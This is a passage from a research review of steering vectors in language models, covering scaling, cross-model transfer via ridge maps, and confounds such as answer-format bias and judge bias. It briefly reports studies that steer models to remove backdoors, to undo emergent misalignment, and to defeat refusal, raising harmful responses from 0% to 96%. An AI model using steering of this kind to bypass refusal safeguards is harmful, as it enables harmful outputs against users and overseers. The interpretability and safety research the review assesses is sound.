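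But all four combinations used the new measure of success, so the analysis suggests that changing the measure was enough to remove the trend. It doesn't show that scaling the pushes would have been enough. Scaling the pushes and choosing the settings together didn't reduce the slope, which rose from 0.22 to 0.31. Raw strengths are still a poor basis for comparison, for the reasons above, but this experiment doesn't show that they caused the apparent rise.

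A more serious concern is that many of the pushes were very strong. Wu and colleagues give an example in which Llama 3.1 8B writes freely while steered with a Paris vector. At a relative strength of 0.2, the vector moved an everyday story to a Parisian street and the text stayed fluent. At 0.35, the model kept repeating "Parisian" and "Paris France". In the main Qwen3 search, the two lowest strengths were 0.25 and 0.5, and the largest models were tested only at 0.5 or above.

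The level at which text breaks down varies by concept and probably by model, so this doesn't mean every result came from a broken model. But the effects are suspiciously large, since an effect of 10 in log probability multiplies the odds of the right words by about 22,000.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed that as steering strength grows, the prompt has less and less influence on the output, until the predicted tokens depend only on the vector. A vector built from sentences about Paris could then make every model favour the word "Paris", which would be little evidence of how any of them handles the concept. This risk is greatest close to the output, and steering worked best at 80% of depth, the deepest layer searched, in every Qwen3 model on the main ladder. By contrast, Ali and colleagues found refusal steering worked best at about 40% of depth, and Hao and colleagues' best layers were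 at 47% and 36%.

The controls also leave some doubt. Wu and colleagues compared each vector with only five random ones, so ranking it against them can't give a p-value below 1/6. They also required the paired concept's vector to reverse the effect, which is a stronger control. Their test words include the concept's name, which appeared in many of the sentences used to build the vectors, so some of the effect may be repetition. The Qwen3 models were trained separately, so any trend across them could reflect differences in data or training methods.

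In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) steered eleven Qwen and Gemma models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, toward 17 categories of disease. They avoided the word problem by scoring an answer letter. They chose the layer and strength on half of their patient notes and tested on the other half. Steering raised the average probability of the correct category in all eleven models, although the intervals for two Gemma models with 27 billion parameters included zero. To three decimal places, the effect was 0.069 in Qwen3 models with both 8 and 30 billion parameters.

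In the Gemma models, the effect fell from 0.015 to 0.001 between 4 and 27 billion parameters in the instruction-tuned versions, but rose from 0.006 to 0.019 in the medical versions. These opposite trends are weak evidence about size, because all six Gemma models did best at a raw strength of 100, the highest that Vaidyanathan and colleagues tried, and their best strength may well have been higher. In a Gemma 3 model, Pinto's vector needed a strength of about 2,320 to reach half its effect, though for a different behaviour.

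### An effect that appears only in the largest model

The clearest candidate for an effect that emerges with model size comes from *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, by Nguyen, Cox and colleagues. The vectors in this study were meant to make models mention planted cues, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong answer to a multiple-choice question.

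In Gemma 3 12B, steering with the professor cue raised the rate of mentions by 26 percentage points on MMLU (a test of general knowledge), 10 points on a set of reasoning problems, and 6 points on hard science questions. The average effects in Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3.5 9B were small and mostly indistinguishable from zero.

The vectors showed a similar pattern. Nguyen and colleagues built a separate vector for each of four cues. In Gemma 3 12B, three of the four pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities between 0.49 and 0.82. In the smaller models, the vectors did not consistently align. Together, these results suggest that a general direction for acknowledging cues forms somewhere above 9 billion parameters.

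However, the agreement between vectors probably depends on the choice of layers. Nguyen and colleagues chose a layer for each cue using probes that were often only slightly better than chance, so in the smallest model they compared vectors from layers 3, 15, 32 and 33. When they instead built vectors from template answers at one middle layer, the average cosine similarity between cues was 0.88 in the smallest model, 0.71 in the Qwen model and 0.88 in the largest. Shared wording in the templates may account for much of that agreement, but the agreement doesn't begin at 12 billion parameters.

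Even without steering, all three models mentioned the cue about half the time on the science questions, so lack of ability doesn't explain the difference either.

The behavioural effect on MMLU isn't sampling noise, since 29% of the 160 questions changed from no mention to a mention and only 3% changed the other way. But it isn't clear that the vector's direction caused the change. Four kinds of vector, some nearly at right angles to each other, raised mentions by 24 to 28 percentage points. Tripling the strength of the main vector from 2.5 to 7.5 also made almost no difference.

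Those strengths may also have been tiny for this model. The study's vectors had length 1. If Pinto's did too, his vector needed a push about 300 times as long as the study's strongest to reach half its effect in the same model. He studied a different behaviour, and the layers may differ. Still, the study's effect barely depends on the direction or size of the push, so it needs to be compared with the effect of random directions, and the study doesn't report that comparison for behaviour.

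Luck could also explain why the largest model was the one that responded. If one of three models responds for a reason unrelated to size, there is a one-in-three chance that it is the largest. The comparison doesn't isolate size either, because the middle model comes from another family.

If the effect emerges with size, it should also appear in Gemma 3 27B and be stronger there than the effect of random vectors. The smaller models should still not show it across a wide range of relative steering strengths, at layers chosen without looking at the test questions. If the larger model doesn't show the effect, or stronger steering produces it in the smaller ones, the original result was probably due to the particular model or the settings.

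### Which size results count for or against a concept direction

The hypothesis would gain the most support if researchers predicted an effect at every model size and then found it at comparable relative strengths, well below the level where text breaks down. They would need to choose each model's layer and strength by the same rule, using separate data, but the effects wouldn't have to be equal. Curves that reach a similar height at different strengths, as in Hao and colleagues' two Llama models, support the claim better than equal effects at one arbitrary strength.

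Wu and colleagues come closest to answering this question for simple concepts. Their results make it unlikely that concept steering stops working in larger models, at least up to 72 billion parameters. They provide much less evidence about whether the models use the directions, or whether the effect would be as consistent at lower steering strengths.

If a steering vector works at only one combination of layer and strength, that counts against it being a real concept direction. A real direction should still have some effect one layer away or with a slightly weaker push. If a joy vector works at layer 14 with a strength of 0.2 but fails at every nearby setting, it is more likely to be a lucky pick from many attempts. Luck is even more likely if the only working setting changes unpredictably with model size.

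Reversals are harder to explain than weak effects. An effect near zero may only mean that the steering was too weak, but weak steering shouldn't reliably reduce joy when the vector points toward joy. Strong steering might, because it can exceed the strength at which the effect peaks. Researchers should therefore check the sign at low strengths before concluding that the effect reverses in a larger model.

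Reversals can also appear in the vectors themselves, without any steering. In Gemma 3 4B, two of Nguyen and colleagues' cue vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.84), even though both should have encouraged the model to mention a cue. This may be because the vectors came from different layers, 33 and 15, but the researchers offer no explanation. Without one, it is hard to argue that both vectors estimate the same concept direction.

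## Can a direction found in one model be carried into another?

Transferring a vector is a harder test than repeating the extraction method in a second model, because the second model receives a converted vector instead of one built from its own activations. The researcher learns the conversion from neutral text, without concept labels, and then predicts that the first model's joy vector, once converted, will make the second model write more joyfully. This prediction could easily fail, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, a converted vector unrelated to joy would almost certainly not have that effect.

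Researchers have tried to carry directions between models since at least 2024. *ConTrans* (2024) moved emotion vectors between five Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, transferred vectors for refusing harmful requests and for removing backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off.

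### Fitting the map

The researcher runs the same neutral texts through models A and B and records one activation per text in each, usually at the last token. This gives a list of paired activations, and the researcher looks for a matrix M and an offset b that predict B's activation from A's:

h_B ≈ M·h_A + b

The two activations can have different lengths, because M has a row for every number in B's activation and a column for every number in A's. Ridge regression finds the M and b that minimise the squared prediction error plus a penalty on large entries in M. M has millions of entries, so without the penalty it could fit chance patterns in a few thousand texts.

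A steering vector is a change in an activation, so the offset drops out. If A's activation moves from h_A to h_A + v, the prediction for B moves by

(M·(h_A + v) + b) − (M·h_A + b) = M·v

Temperature conversion works the same way. To convert a reading from Celsius to Fahrenheit, you multiply by 1.8 and add 32. To convert a change in temperature, you only multiply by 1.8, so a rise of 10 degrees Celsius is a rise of 18 degrees Fahrenheit.

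A probe needs a different rule. It is a list of weights w that turns an activation into a score, w·h_A. To use A's probe on B, the researcher has to estimate A's activation from B's, which takes a separately fitted reverse map, h_A ≈ N·h_B + c. Substituting this into the score gives

w·h_A ≈ (Nᵀw)·h_B + w·c

where Nᵀ is N with its rows and columns swapped. The probe for B is therefore Nᵀw. The constant w·c shifts every score equally and doesn't affect which text scores higher.

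A two-dimensional example shows why the choice of rule matters. Suppose an activation (x, y) in model A always corresponds to (2y + 5, x + 1) in model B. The steering vector (2, 1) in A then becomes (2, 2) in B. For instance, moving A from (1, 2) to (3, 3) corresponds to moving B from (9, 2) to (11, 4).

Suppose (2, 1) is also A's probe. It scores a text at (2, 0) as 4 and a text at (0, 3) as 3. In B these texts are at (5, 3) and (11, 1). The reverse map takes (p, q) in B to (q − 1, p/2 − 2.5) in A, so the correct probe for B is (0.5, 2), which gives scores of 8.5 and 7.5 and keeps the order. Carrying the probe as if it were a steering vector gives (2, 2), which produces scores of 16 and 24 and reverses the order. If B were just a rotated copy of A, both rules would give the same vector. They differ here because the map also stretches one of the axes.

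### The best probe is not the best push

Sadeghi and Becker used both rules to compare how well probes and steering vectors transfer between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B. Their finding that the two roles favour different directions inside each model, mentioned earlier, came from testing a range of directions

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹·v

where v is the mean difference, Σ describes how activations vary among texts of the same class, and I is the identity matrix. A very large λ makes Σ irrelevant and gives back the mean difference. A smaller λ tilts the direction away from dimensions where texts of the same class vary a lot, which helps a probe but not a push.

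Like Luo and colleagues, Sadeghi and Becker compared all directions at the same level of side effect, which they measured as the average change in next-token predictions on 200 neutral sentences. They set the level to the change caused by a small push along the model's own mean difference. This push was 10% of the activation's length in Llama and Qwen and 1% in Gemma, so broken text is a much smaller concern than with the strong pushes in Wu and colleagues' comparison of 17 models.

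The best probes scored a text with the concept above a text without it 96% to 98% of the time, where 50% is chance. The mean difference did so 60% to 89% of the time. But on truthfulness, the direction near the best probe had 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect. The contrast is most striking in Gemma, where the mean difference was barely better than chance as a probe but still steered the model.

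For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and directions between the two steered 27% to 56% better. When the probe and the steering test used the same texts, that advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The best steering direction still lay closer to the mean difference than the best probe did.

### Transfer between three model families

Sadeghi and Becker fitted the maps on 12,800 Wikipedia texts and chose the ridge penalty on another 3,200. They cut each text at the end of a word, so the last token fell on the same word in every model. The three models give six ordered pairs, and testing two concepts on each pair gives twelve cases. The table shows how much of the receiving model's own performance each transferred direction kept. For probes, this is the share of performance above chance, so if the original probe scores 96%, a transferred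 probe that keeps 85% would score about 89%.

| From → to | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama → Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen → Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen → Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

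Probes kept 81% to 91%, and steering vectors kept less than probes in 11 of the 12 cases. However, Sadeghi and Becker had decided in advance to count 80% or more as strong sharing and less than 50% as weak. By that rule, one case showed strong sharing for the probe and weak sharing for steering, two showed strong sharing for both, and nine were inconclusive because steering fell between the thresholds. Those nine cases leave open whether probes and steering vectors transfer differently, but they are no reason to doubt that steering transferred, since even the weakest vector kept 44% of the effect.

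The gap between probes and steering may be smaller than it looks. A probe near the maximum score can lose much of its ability to separate two classes before its ranking gets much worse. On a scale that corrects for this, probes kept 65% to 79% of that ability, and steering vectors kept less than probes in 9 of the twelve cases rather than 11. The maps explained 48% to 70% of the variation in the receiving model's activations on new neutral text, but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment, so some of the lost steering effect may come from errors in the maps. The twelve cases also come from only three models, and anything unusual about Gemma would affect eight of the cases.

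The wrong rule served as a control. When Sadeghi and Becker used the probe rule to carry the same mean differences, the resulting vectors steered less well in all twelve cases at the same side effect. The four vectors from Gemma kept between −13% and 7% of the effect, compared with 62% to 81% under the correct rule. So an arbitrary push of that size is not enough, and the correct rule was derived before anyone saw the results.

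A transferred vector can also work without resembling the receiving model's own vector. The sentiment vectors from Llama and Qwen had cosine similarities of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's mean difference, yet they had 72% and 70% of its effect. Sadeghi and Becker think this is because most of the length of Gemma's mean difference lies along directions that have little to do with sentiment. In the other ten cases, the similarity was between 0.53 and 0.81.

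### When the map has already seen the concept

Huang and colleagues report much stronger transfer, with carried vectors often working better than the receiving model's own. They tested eleven concepts on chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Seven of the concepts, including corrigibility, sycophancy and refusal, came from Panickssery and colleagues' two-choice questions. The other four, harmfulness, fairness, happiness and fear, came from Zou and colleagues. In the most extreme example, a vector from Qwen2 raised the share of harmful responses in Llama 2 from 0% to 96%.

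Their main map, however, came from the same texts as the vector. They fitted it by ordinary least squares, with no penalty, on 128 to 1,000 examples per concept. An activation in these models has several thousand entries, so there are more unknowns than equations and the map can fit every text exactly. As noted earlier, an exact fit makes the "transferred" mean difference the same as the receiving model's own. The results are consistent with this. The average probability of the corrigible answer in Llama 2 was 91.2% with its own vector and 91.4% with either Qwen2's or Llama 3.1's. The main experiment therefore hardly tests transfer for these seven concepts.

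Huang and colleagues also ran a harder test with a map fitted on texts for a different concept. Of the concepts they tested, happiness is the closest to the joy vector in our example. GPT-4o mini rated 50 responses per condition on a scale from 0 to 10.

| From → to | No steering | Own vector | Map from happiness texts | Map from another concept's texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 → Llama 2 | 5.56 | 8.52 | 9.16 | 6.34 |
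| Llama 3.1 → Llama 2 | 5.56 | 8.52 | 8.92 | 5.72 |
| Llama 2 → Qwen2 | 3.82 | 7.04 | 7.32 | 3.88 |
| Llama 3.1 → Qwen2 | 3.82 | 7.04 | 7.66 | 7.42 |
| Llama 2 → Llama 3.1 | 5.51 | 8.74 | 9.34 | 6.68 |
| Qwen2 → Llama 3.1 | 5.51 | 8.74 | 7.72 | 7.72 |

With the harder map, two vectors worked about as well as before, two kept part of their effect and two did almost nothing. The steering strengths were chosen by hand for each vector, which probably makes the successes look better than they are. The fear vectors did worse, and both of those carried into Llama 2 made its responses slightly less fearful than they were without steering.

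Huang and colleagues describe this as strong generalisation across concepts, with only 17 failures in 216 cases. But their table contains 108 comparisons, and the score moved the wrong way in 22 of them. For the seven two-choice concepts, it did so in 4 of 42 comparisons when the test used the same two-choice format as the vectors, and in 16 of 42 when the models wrote freely. The vectors themselves are part of the problem, since the models' own vectors also failed in 5 of 21 free-writing tests. Still, a map fitted on one set of two-choice questions may carry whatever distinguishes one answer letter from the other well, which would help with every concept in the same format.

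### From small models to large ones

Huang and colleagues also carried a harmfulness vector from Qwen2 0.5B into Qwen2 7B. The vector produced at most 54% harmful responses in the small model, but up to 88% in the large one. The map again came from the harmfulness texts, and the large model's own vector also achieved exactly 88%. It is therefore more likely that the map largely reconstructed that vector than that it transferred something new from the small model.

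*VERS* (2026) gives better evidence for transfer within a single model family. It used ridge maps to carry a direction from Qwen3-1.7B into larger Qwen3 models. The direction shortened their reasoning and reduced the number of paragraphs expressing doubt at every size tested, up to 235 billion parameters. The paper tuned the steering strength for each model on separate development data.

Transfer within a family can also fail badly. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) transferred language-switching vectors between Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. On one task involving Bulgarian and English, the smaller model had an accuracy of 0.31 with its own vector and 0.01 with the larger model's. Vectors for languages common in web text transferred better, which might mean that models represent concepts most similarly when those concepts are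 common in all their training data.

### What else a map can carry

If model A's joy vector mixes joy with exclamation marks, a linear map can carry both into model B. Transfer is therefore good evidence that the vector isn't an artifact of model A, but much weaker evidence that it represents only joy.

A flexible map can succeed by using information that neither model relied on. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) describes this problem in image classifiers joined by a fitted layer. It should matter less when the researcher fits the map to neutral text, since the map is then not optimised to produce a particular behaviour.

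The first control to run is a random direction in the receiving model, at a strength that causes the same side effect as the transferred vector. Sadeghi and Becker ran this control only for a third concept, "unknown", which makes a model more likely to say it doesn't know the answer. On questions that the models had answered wrongly and inconsistently, one random direction raised the rate of these replies by 7 percentage points in Llama, 9 in Qwen and 1 in Gemma. Transferred vectors raised it by 13 and 14 points in Llama, 12 and 24 in Qwen, and 10 and 7 in Gemma. By the usual calculation, the vector from Llama had 40% of the effect of Qwen's own vector, but this fell to about 14% after subtracting the random direction's effect from both. A single random direction is an unreliable baseline, but the comparison shows that much of a transfer ratio can come from steering in general rather than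 from the particular direction.

Huang and colleagues replaced their map with a random matrix, and the models then chose between the two answers roughly at random. This doesn't show much about whether the vector's direction matters, because the random matrix would also have made the vector about 60 times longer, judging by the matrix sizes they report. A vector that long would disrupt the model whichever way it pointed.

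*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) compares steering vectors with control vectors of the same length. Syed trained four small models from different families on insecure code, after which they inserted code into answers to unrelated questions. Subtracting each model's own mean-difference vector greatly reduced this, while random vectors of equal length had little effect in three of the four models. He then carried the vectors between models using linear maps fitted by ridge regression. Six of the twelve transfers worked, removing code from 13 to 46 of 115 answers. But in all six, a random vector or one at right angles to the transferred vector reduced the code insertion at least half as much.

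Syed concludes that transferred directions have real but non-specific effects. Vector length may explain much of this. In Qwen, random vectors of the same length as its own vector did almost nothing, while random vectors of the same length as the one transferred from Gemma removed a lot of code. So the transferred vector was probably much longer, and long enough to disrupt the model whatever its direction. Shorter versions of it might have revealed a specific effect. Until someone tests them, these six successes are not evidence for a shared direction.

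Pinto cites a test by Agarwal (2026) of all 20 ordered pairs of five models. Transferred vectors succeeded 71.0% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the models' own vectors and 65.7% for the baseline. The advantage of the transferred vectors was not statistically significant. The models' own vectors beat the baseline by only 2.3 percentage points, so there was little effect to transfer.

### Mismatched pairs and other concepts

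Another control is to fit the map on mismatched text, pairing A's activation on one sentence with B's activation on another. This map would reflect where B's activations usually lie, but not how they correspond to A's activations on the same text. If it transferred joy as well as the real map did, the success would come from the general shape of B's activations. Neither Sadeghi and Becker nor Huang and colleagues ran this control.

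Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, ran a version of this test. For each word, they used the model's derivatives, rather than mean differences, to calculate the direction that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. For each of 56 ordered pairs of models from different families, they fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and used it to carry the directions for 300 other words from one model to the other. A rotation can't stretch or skew the space, so it has far less freedom than a ridge map to create a spurious match.

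They then measured how steering toward each word changed the probabilities of 2,499 other words. A vector for "dog" should raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". Around the middle layers, the changes caused by the transferred vector and by the receiving model's own vector had a rank correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.85 for an unrestricted linear map and about zero when the words were mismatched. This is a much stricter test of specificity than checking whether one score went up. However, the map was fitted on matching words rather than neutral text, the added vectors were about as long as a typical activation, and results for directions that produce single words may be weak evidence about a concept as broad as joy.

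Murphy and Brostow also carried word directions from language models into 19 image classifiers trained without text. The transferred vectors raised the score of the matching object in all 437 pairs, while mismatched ones had almost no effect. Quirks of web text can't easily explain this, because only the language models were trained on any. However, the transferred vectors had only 23% of the effect of the classifier's own vectors, and about two-thirds of the increase was shared with closely related objects.

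| Study | Random direction | Map from mismatched pairs | Effect on other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Becker | For "unknown" only | No | No |
| Huang and colleagues | Random matrix, size not matched | No | No |
| Syed | Yes, and all six transfers failed at least one control | No | No |
| Murphy and Brostow | Yes | Yes | Yes, for single words |

For a concept such as joy, the last column matters most, because a vector that encodes exclamation marks along with joy would pass both of the other controls. A researcher could transfer separate vectors for joy and exclamation marks into another model with the same neutral-text map, then run the usual cross-concept test there. If the joy vector mainly increased joy and the exclamation-mark vector did not affect joy, it would be hard to argue that the joy vector was confounded with exclamation marks in both models. None of the three studies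 that transferred mean differences or similar concept vectors measured this.

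## Which shared causes could make a false result replicate?

Testing more models doesn't rule out an artefact they all share, such as exclamation marks mixed into a joy vector. Shared artefacts can also come from the test questions, the scoring, the disturbance that any added vector causes, or the models' common ancestry. Even without an artefact, replication can mislead if researchers don't report the models where steering failed. Most of these problems are fairly simple to control for.

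### The same test questions

Steering researchers often reuse each other's materials, as Huang and colleagues did with Panickssery and colleagues' two-choice questions. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) included some of the same behaviours in a much larger test of 40 question sets, most of which came from a collection that a language model had written.

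They built mean-difference vectors for Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat and tried each vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to +1.5. For each question, they measured how the gap between the two answers' logits changed with strength, and called the slope "steerability". A negative slope means the vector pushed the model away from the intended answer. In several of the 40 question sets, almost half the questions had a negative slope.

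The answer format explained part of this. Tan and colleagues balanced their data so that the answer matching the behaviour was "A" as often as "B" and, where those labels were used, "Yes" as often as "No". Many vectors still worked much better when the matching answer had one particular label. "Yes" usually had an advantage over "No", but the favoured letter varied by dataset, with "B" favoured for corrigibility and "A" for a dataset about whether the model knows it is a language model.

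Suppose a vector's slope is 3 on questions where "Yes" matches the behaviour and −1 where "No" does. If the two influences simply add up, the behaviour contributes the average, 1, and the word "Yes" contributes half the difference, 2. The vector then pushes toward "Yes" twice as hard as toward the behaviour. A test in which "Yes" always matched the behaviour would give a slope of 3 in every model with the same bias. A balanced test would give the correct average of 1 but would not show that steering backfired on half the questions. Reporting the slope separately for each arrangement of the answers controls for this.

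Mostly the same sets were easy to steer in both models. The models' steerability scores had a rank correlation of 0.77 across the sets, and 0.59 when Tan and colleagues added prompt instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. They concluded that steerability is "mostly a property of the dataset".

Noise wouldn't make the same behaviours easier to steer in two models with different sizes, designs and training data, so the correlation must have a real cause. Both models may represent the same behaviours clearly, and Tan and colleagues suggest that models may be converging on similar concepts. But both models also received the same questions. If one behaviour's questions are worded clearly and consistently and another's are muddled, the first behaviour will probably be easier to steer in any model, whatever that model represents. The 0.77 correlation also can't be used in the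 earlier formula for the effective number of models, because that formula needs the correlation between the models' errors, and 0.77 includes any real differences between behaviours.

A crossed experiment could test whether the concepts or the questions better explain the replication. Two teams would independently write questions for the same 40 behaviours, and a researcher would test both sets of questions in both models. If the same behaviours steered well with both sets, that would favour the concepts. If a behaviour steered well with one set and badly with the other in both models, the questions would be the better explanation.

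Changing the prompts partly addressed this. Steerability before and after the change had a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, so the vectors weren't tied to one exact prompt. But the underlying questions and the two-choice format stayed the same.

### Vectors that follow the model's own answer

More radically, *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that vectors for truthfulness or safety track which answer the model is already most likely to give. The paper defines an answer's "basin" as all the continuations that lead to that answer, and the basin's mass as their total probability. On this account, the direction that seems to separate right answers from wrong ones actually separates likely answers from unlikely ones.

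A vector could appear to promote truth in many models by only strengthening each model's existing preference. Suppose it adds 0.5 to the log odds of whichever answer the model favours. If a model favours the right answer on 80% of questions, the right answer's log odds rise by 0.5 on those questions and fall by 0.5 on the rest, for an average gain of 0.3. The average gain would be 0.2 in a model that favours the right answer 70% of the time, and 0.4 in one that does so 90% of the time. The result would therefore replicate in every competent model, and the effect would even appear to grow with model size, although the vector carries no information about truth.

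Yu and colleagues found a reversal of this kind in Gemma 3 4B. They built a vector by subtracting average activations on wrong answers from those on right answers, using questions about social bias and safety. Steering with this vector gave a larger boost to whichever answer the model already favoured, even when that answer was wrong.

They also trained probes to recognise correct answers in four Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 models. They trained one kind of probe on questions where the model strongly favoured the correct answer, and the other on questions where it strongly favoured a wrong one. The labels were accurate in both cases. On new questions, the first kind beat a baseline that picks the answer to whose text the model assigns the highest probability, and the second kind did worse than the baseline. This happened in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

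They also trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, to predict which answer in each pair the model gave a higher probability. On new science questions, these probes picked the correct answer 70% to 83% of the time, 14 to 28 percentage points above the baseline.

These are good reasons to doubt some truthfulness vectors, but the paper's subtitle, "We Are Not Probing or Steering Concepts", goes too far. The steering reversal comes from one small base model, and most of the experiments use fixed answer options, whereas free writing steered with a joy vector has no correct answer. The probes trained on wrong answers may also have learned to recognise plausibility, which is arguably a concept too, since the wrong answers a model finds likely are often the more plausible ones.

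Yu and colleagues also report that vectors from questions where the model favours the right answer point in nearly the opposite direction to vectors from questions where it favours the wrong one. They show this in a two-dimensional projection fitted to the same differences that make up the vectors. Two vectors can look opposite in such a projection and still be similar in the thousands of dimensions it leaves out.

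Researchers can easily test for this problem by recording which answer the model prefers without steering, then reporting the effect separately for questions where that preference is right and where it is wrong. A truthfulness vector should help in both groups. Existing preferences might also explain some of the reversals in Tan and colleagues' data, since a vector that strengthens them would have the opposite of its intended effect wherever the model starts out favouring the other answer.

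### The same scoring

A vector can also raise a score without changing what the score is supposed to measure. For example, a Paris vector might only make the model more likely to output the word "Paris". If the score comes from a questionnaire, a vector may change how a model describes itself without changing how it behaves.

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They steered four models from different developers (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Ministral 3 8B) toward and away from risk. The models answered two questionnaires, one about personality and one about willingness to take risks, and played two games, turning over cards in one and pumping up a balloon in the other. In both games, the player decides how far to pursue a reward when going further risks a loss.

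The team built vectors in nine ways, which fall into four groups by source: descriptions of risk-taking people, broad personality profiles that never mention risk, the model's own choices in the games, and instructions for playing those games. The table shows each group's typical effect in standard deviations of the effects of random vectors. An effect had to exceed 3.5 to count.

| Source of the vector | Effect on behaviour | Effect on questionnaires |
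|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-takers | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Instructions for the game | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |

The vectors in the first two rows passed 31 of 40 questionnaire tests and none of the 40 behaviour tests. Stronger steering didn't change this pattern. With questionnaires alone, the team would have reported a risk-taking direction that replicates across four model families. The baseline is a little rough because it comes from eight random vectors per model, but that hardly matters for a result of 0 out of 40.

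By contrast, the vectors built from the model's own choices passed all 16 behaviour tests but kept only 7% of their effect when the team tried them in the other game. A vector that makes a model turn over more cards but barely affects how it pumps a balloon is probably not a general direction for risk.

Only the vectors built from instructions affected both measures, and the wording of those instructions explains much of the vectors' effect on behaviour. One instruction told the model to take maximum risks and flip as many cards as possible, which mixes risk with large quantities. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore built twelve "shortcut" directions for features such as wording, quantities and response format, and removed them from the steering vectors. The instruction vectors kept 32% of their effect on behaviour (95% interval 18% to 47%), and that effect no longer stood out from that of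 random vectors at any strength. The vectors built from the model's own choices kept 74% of theirs.

The 32% may be too low or too high. Players in the card game take more risk by turning over more cards, so removing everything related to quantity probably also removes some of the intended effect. But the twelve directions may have missed other shortcuts, which would make 32% too high. The gap between questionnaires and behaviour for the first two groups doesn't depend on this step.

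A vector can pass both behavioural and questionnaire tests without being a single risk direction. When the team added a vector that affected behaviour to one that affected questionnaire answers, both measures moved the same way 91% of the time. When they reversed the questionnaire vector, the two measures moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. A vector that happened to combine two unrelated parts could therefore look like a general disposition in every model.

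Researchers often use one language model to judge the free text written by every model they steer. Such judges are known to give their own writing higher scores. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 newer models. 44% of the effects had largely disappeared, but this bias was one of only three that had grown stronger.

This bias is less of a problem for steering, because researchers compare steered and unsteered text from the same model. If a judge adds half a point to everything a Qwen model writes, both scores rise equally and the difference between them stays the same. An error is more serious when it depends on something that steering changes. For example, a judge that counts exclamation marks as joy would give a higher joy score in every model where the vector adds exclamation marks. To check for this, the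 researcher can remove the exclamation marks from both sets of texts and score them again, or have people rate a sample without knowing which texts were steered. A second automated judge is a weaker check, because it may make the same mistake.

Multiple-choice benchmarks can also miss the damage that steering does to written answers. Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) found this in *Ghost Hunt* when they tried to use steering to switch off backdoors in 16 models. A study that scores only answer options could therefore report a precise, harmless effect in many models even though steering had badly damaged their writing.

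### Disturbance that looks like detection

Adding any large enough vector to a model's activations disturbs the model, and some tests will register the disturbance as the intended effect. The best case study is concept injection, in which a researcher adds a steering vector for a concept such as oceans and asks the model whether it notices an injected thought. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced the experiment in late 2025, and his paper *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude models sometimes notice the injection and name the right concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength.

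When a model detects an added vector and correctly outputs "oceans", the result seems to confirm that the vector represents oceans in the model. Researchers later repeated this experiment on many open models, so it is a useful test of how much replication can establish.

*Introspection or entropy?*, a blog post, covers 14 open models from five families. Its author injected vectors for 50 concepts and asked the models both the usual question about injected thoughts and unrelated questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" In many of the models, the injection shifted answers to both kinds of question toward "yes". The post argues that steering makes models less certain in general, so that a firm "no" becomes a hesitant one.

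Lindsey had already run a control with unrelated questions and found that the model didn't say "yes" to them more often. But counting answers can miss a large shift in the logits. Suppose the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit is −8 when the model is asked whether the Earth is flat and −2 when it is asked about an injected thought, and steering shrinks both gaps by 40%. The first gap becomes −4.8, so the probability of "yes" rises from 0.03% to 0.8%, which is hard to notice when counting answers. The second becomes −1.2, so the probability rises from 12% to 23%. Only the question about injected thoughts seems to respond, even though the flat Earth question moved four times as far in logits.

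The author tested whether the models recognised the particular concept by injecting either the ocean vector or a vector for something very different, such as masquerades, and then asking about oceans. A model that recognised the concept should be more likely to answer "yes" after the ocean vector was injected. None of the 14 models showed a statistically significant difference.

The post's headline result is less convincing. The post subtracts the shift on unrelated questions from the shift on the injection question and gets an average of 0.013 over all models, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.16. But the scores for individual models range from −2.83 in Qwen-32B to +4.14 in Qwen-1.7B. If the interval reflected variation between models, the four most extreme scores alone would make it about ±1. An average near zero therefore doesn't show that the typical model has no effect. The subtraction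 could also hide some real detection. If firm answers move further than less firm ones, control questions with very firm answers will shift more than the injection question. Control questions that start with a gap similar to the injection question's would be better.

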